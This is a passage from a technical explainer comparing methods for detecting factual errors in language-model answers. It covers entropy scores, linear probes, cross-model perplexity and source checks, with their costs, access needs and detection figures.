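Checking only the flagged answers cuts the number of answers that need a search by 86.5%. It also raises far fewer false alarms than checking every answer, because a right answer must fail both tests to be marked wrong. However, it misses eight more errors than checking every answer does. A perfect source check would catch all 40 flagged errors and clear the detector's 95 false alarms, but the system would still miss the 10 errors the detector didn't flag.

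Those 10 errors are likely to include most of the confident ones if the detector relies on uncertainty. Checking the 865 unflagged answers takes 87 searches for each error, compared with 3.4 for the flagged answers. A second detector that misses different errors, such as a cross-model score, could pick out some of the 10 for a search.

The two methods may not be independent in practice. If a developer trains a probe on labels from a web search and then uses the same kind of search to check the probe's alarms, a correct but obscure name could fail both tests. The combination would then clear fewer false alarms than the table shows.

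### Work, access and evidence

The approaches also differ in what they need and in what they give the user:

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access | Labelled examples | What a user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | A few, to set a threshold | A score |
| Linear probe | Almost none | Hidden states | Hundreds to thousands | Highlighted words |
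| Semantic entropy | Five to ten more answers, and comparisons between them | Text, ideally with token probabilities | A few, to set a threshold | Answers that differ |
| Cross-model perplexity | One pass through a second model | Text, and the second model's token probabilities | A few, to set a threshold | Words the second model found improbable |
| Source check | Searches and a judgement for each claim | Text and a collection of sources | None if a general model does the judging | The passage and who published it |

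Some internal signals require a lot of extra computation. InnerExpert makes a model take two and a half to three times as long to generate text, and SeaKR needs 10 to 15 model calls per question. A linear probe adds only one small calculation per token, because the model has already computed the hidden states.

Source checks take the most work on long answers. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and model calls. A system must also wait for a complete claim before it can search for evidence, while a probe can stop the model mid-sentence. The delay matters most for agents that act on their own answers. Lin and colleagues point out that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to prevent an early mistake. In their experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success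 better than a baseline that used only the step number.

A developer pays for a probe's labels once but pays for a source check's searches with every answer, so a probe costs less for a system that answers many questions. Developers can also share labels and reuse them across models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, and the researchers have published their labelled data.

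A developer who can't read a model's hidden states can still get a score for each word by running the text through an open model with a probe. This takes one extra pass.

Highlighting a date shows the reader where to look but doesn't supply the correct date. A source can, but reading sources takes time. In the example above, someone who read a passage for each of the detector's 135 alarms would find that 95 of the flagged answers were correct.
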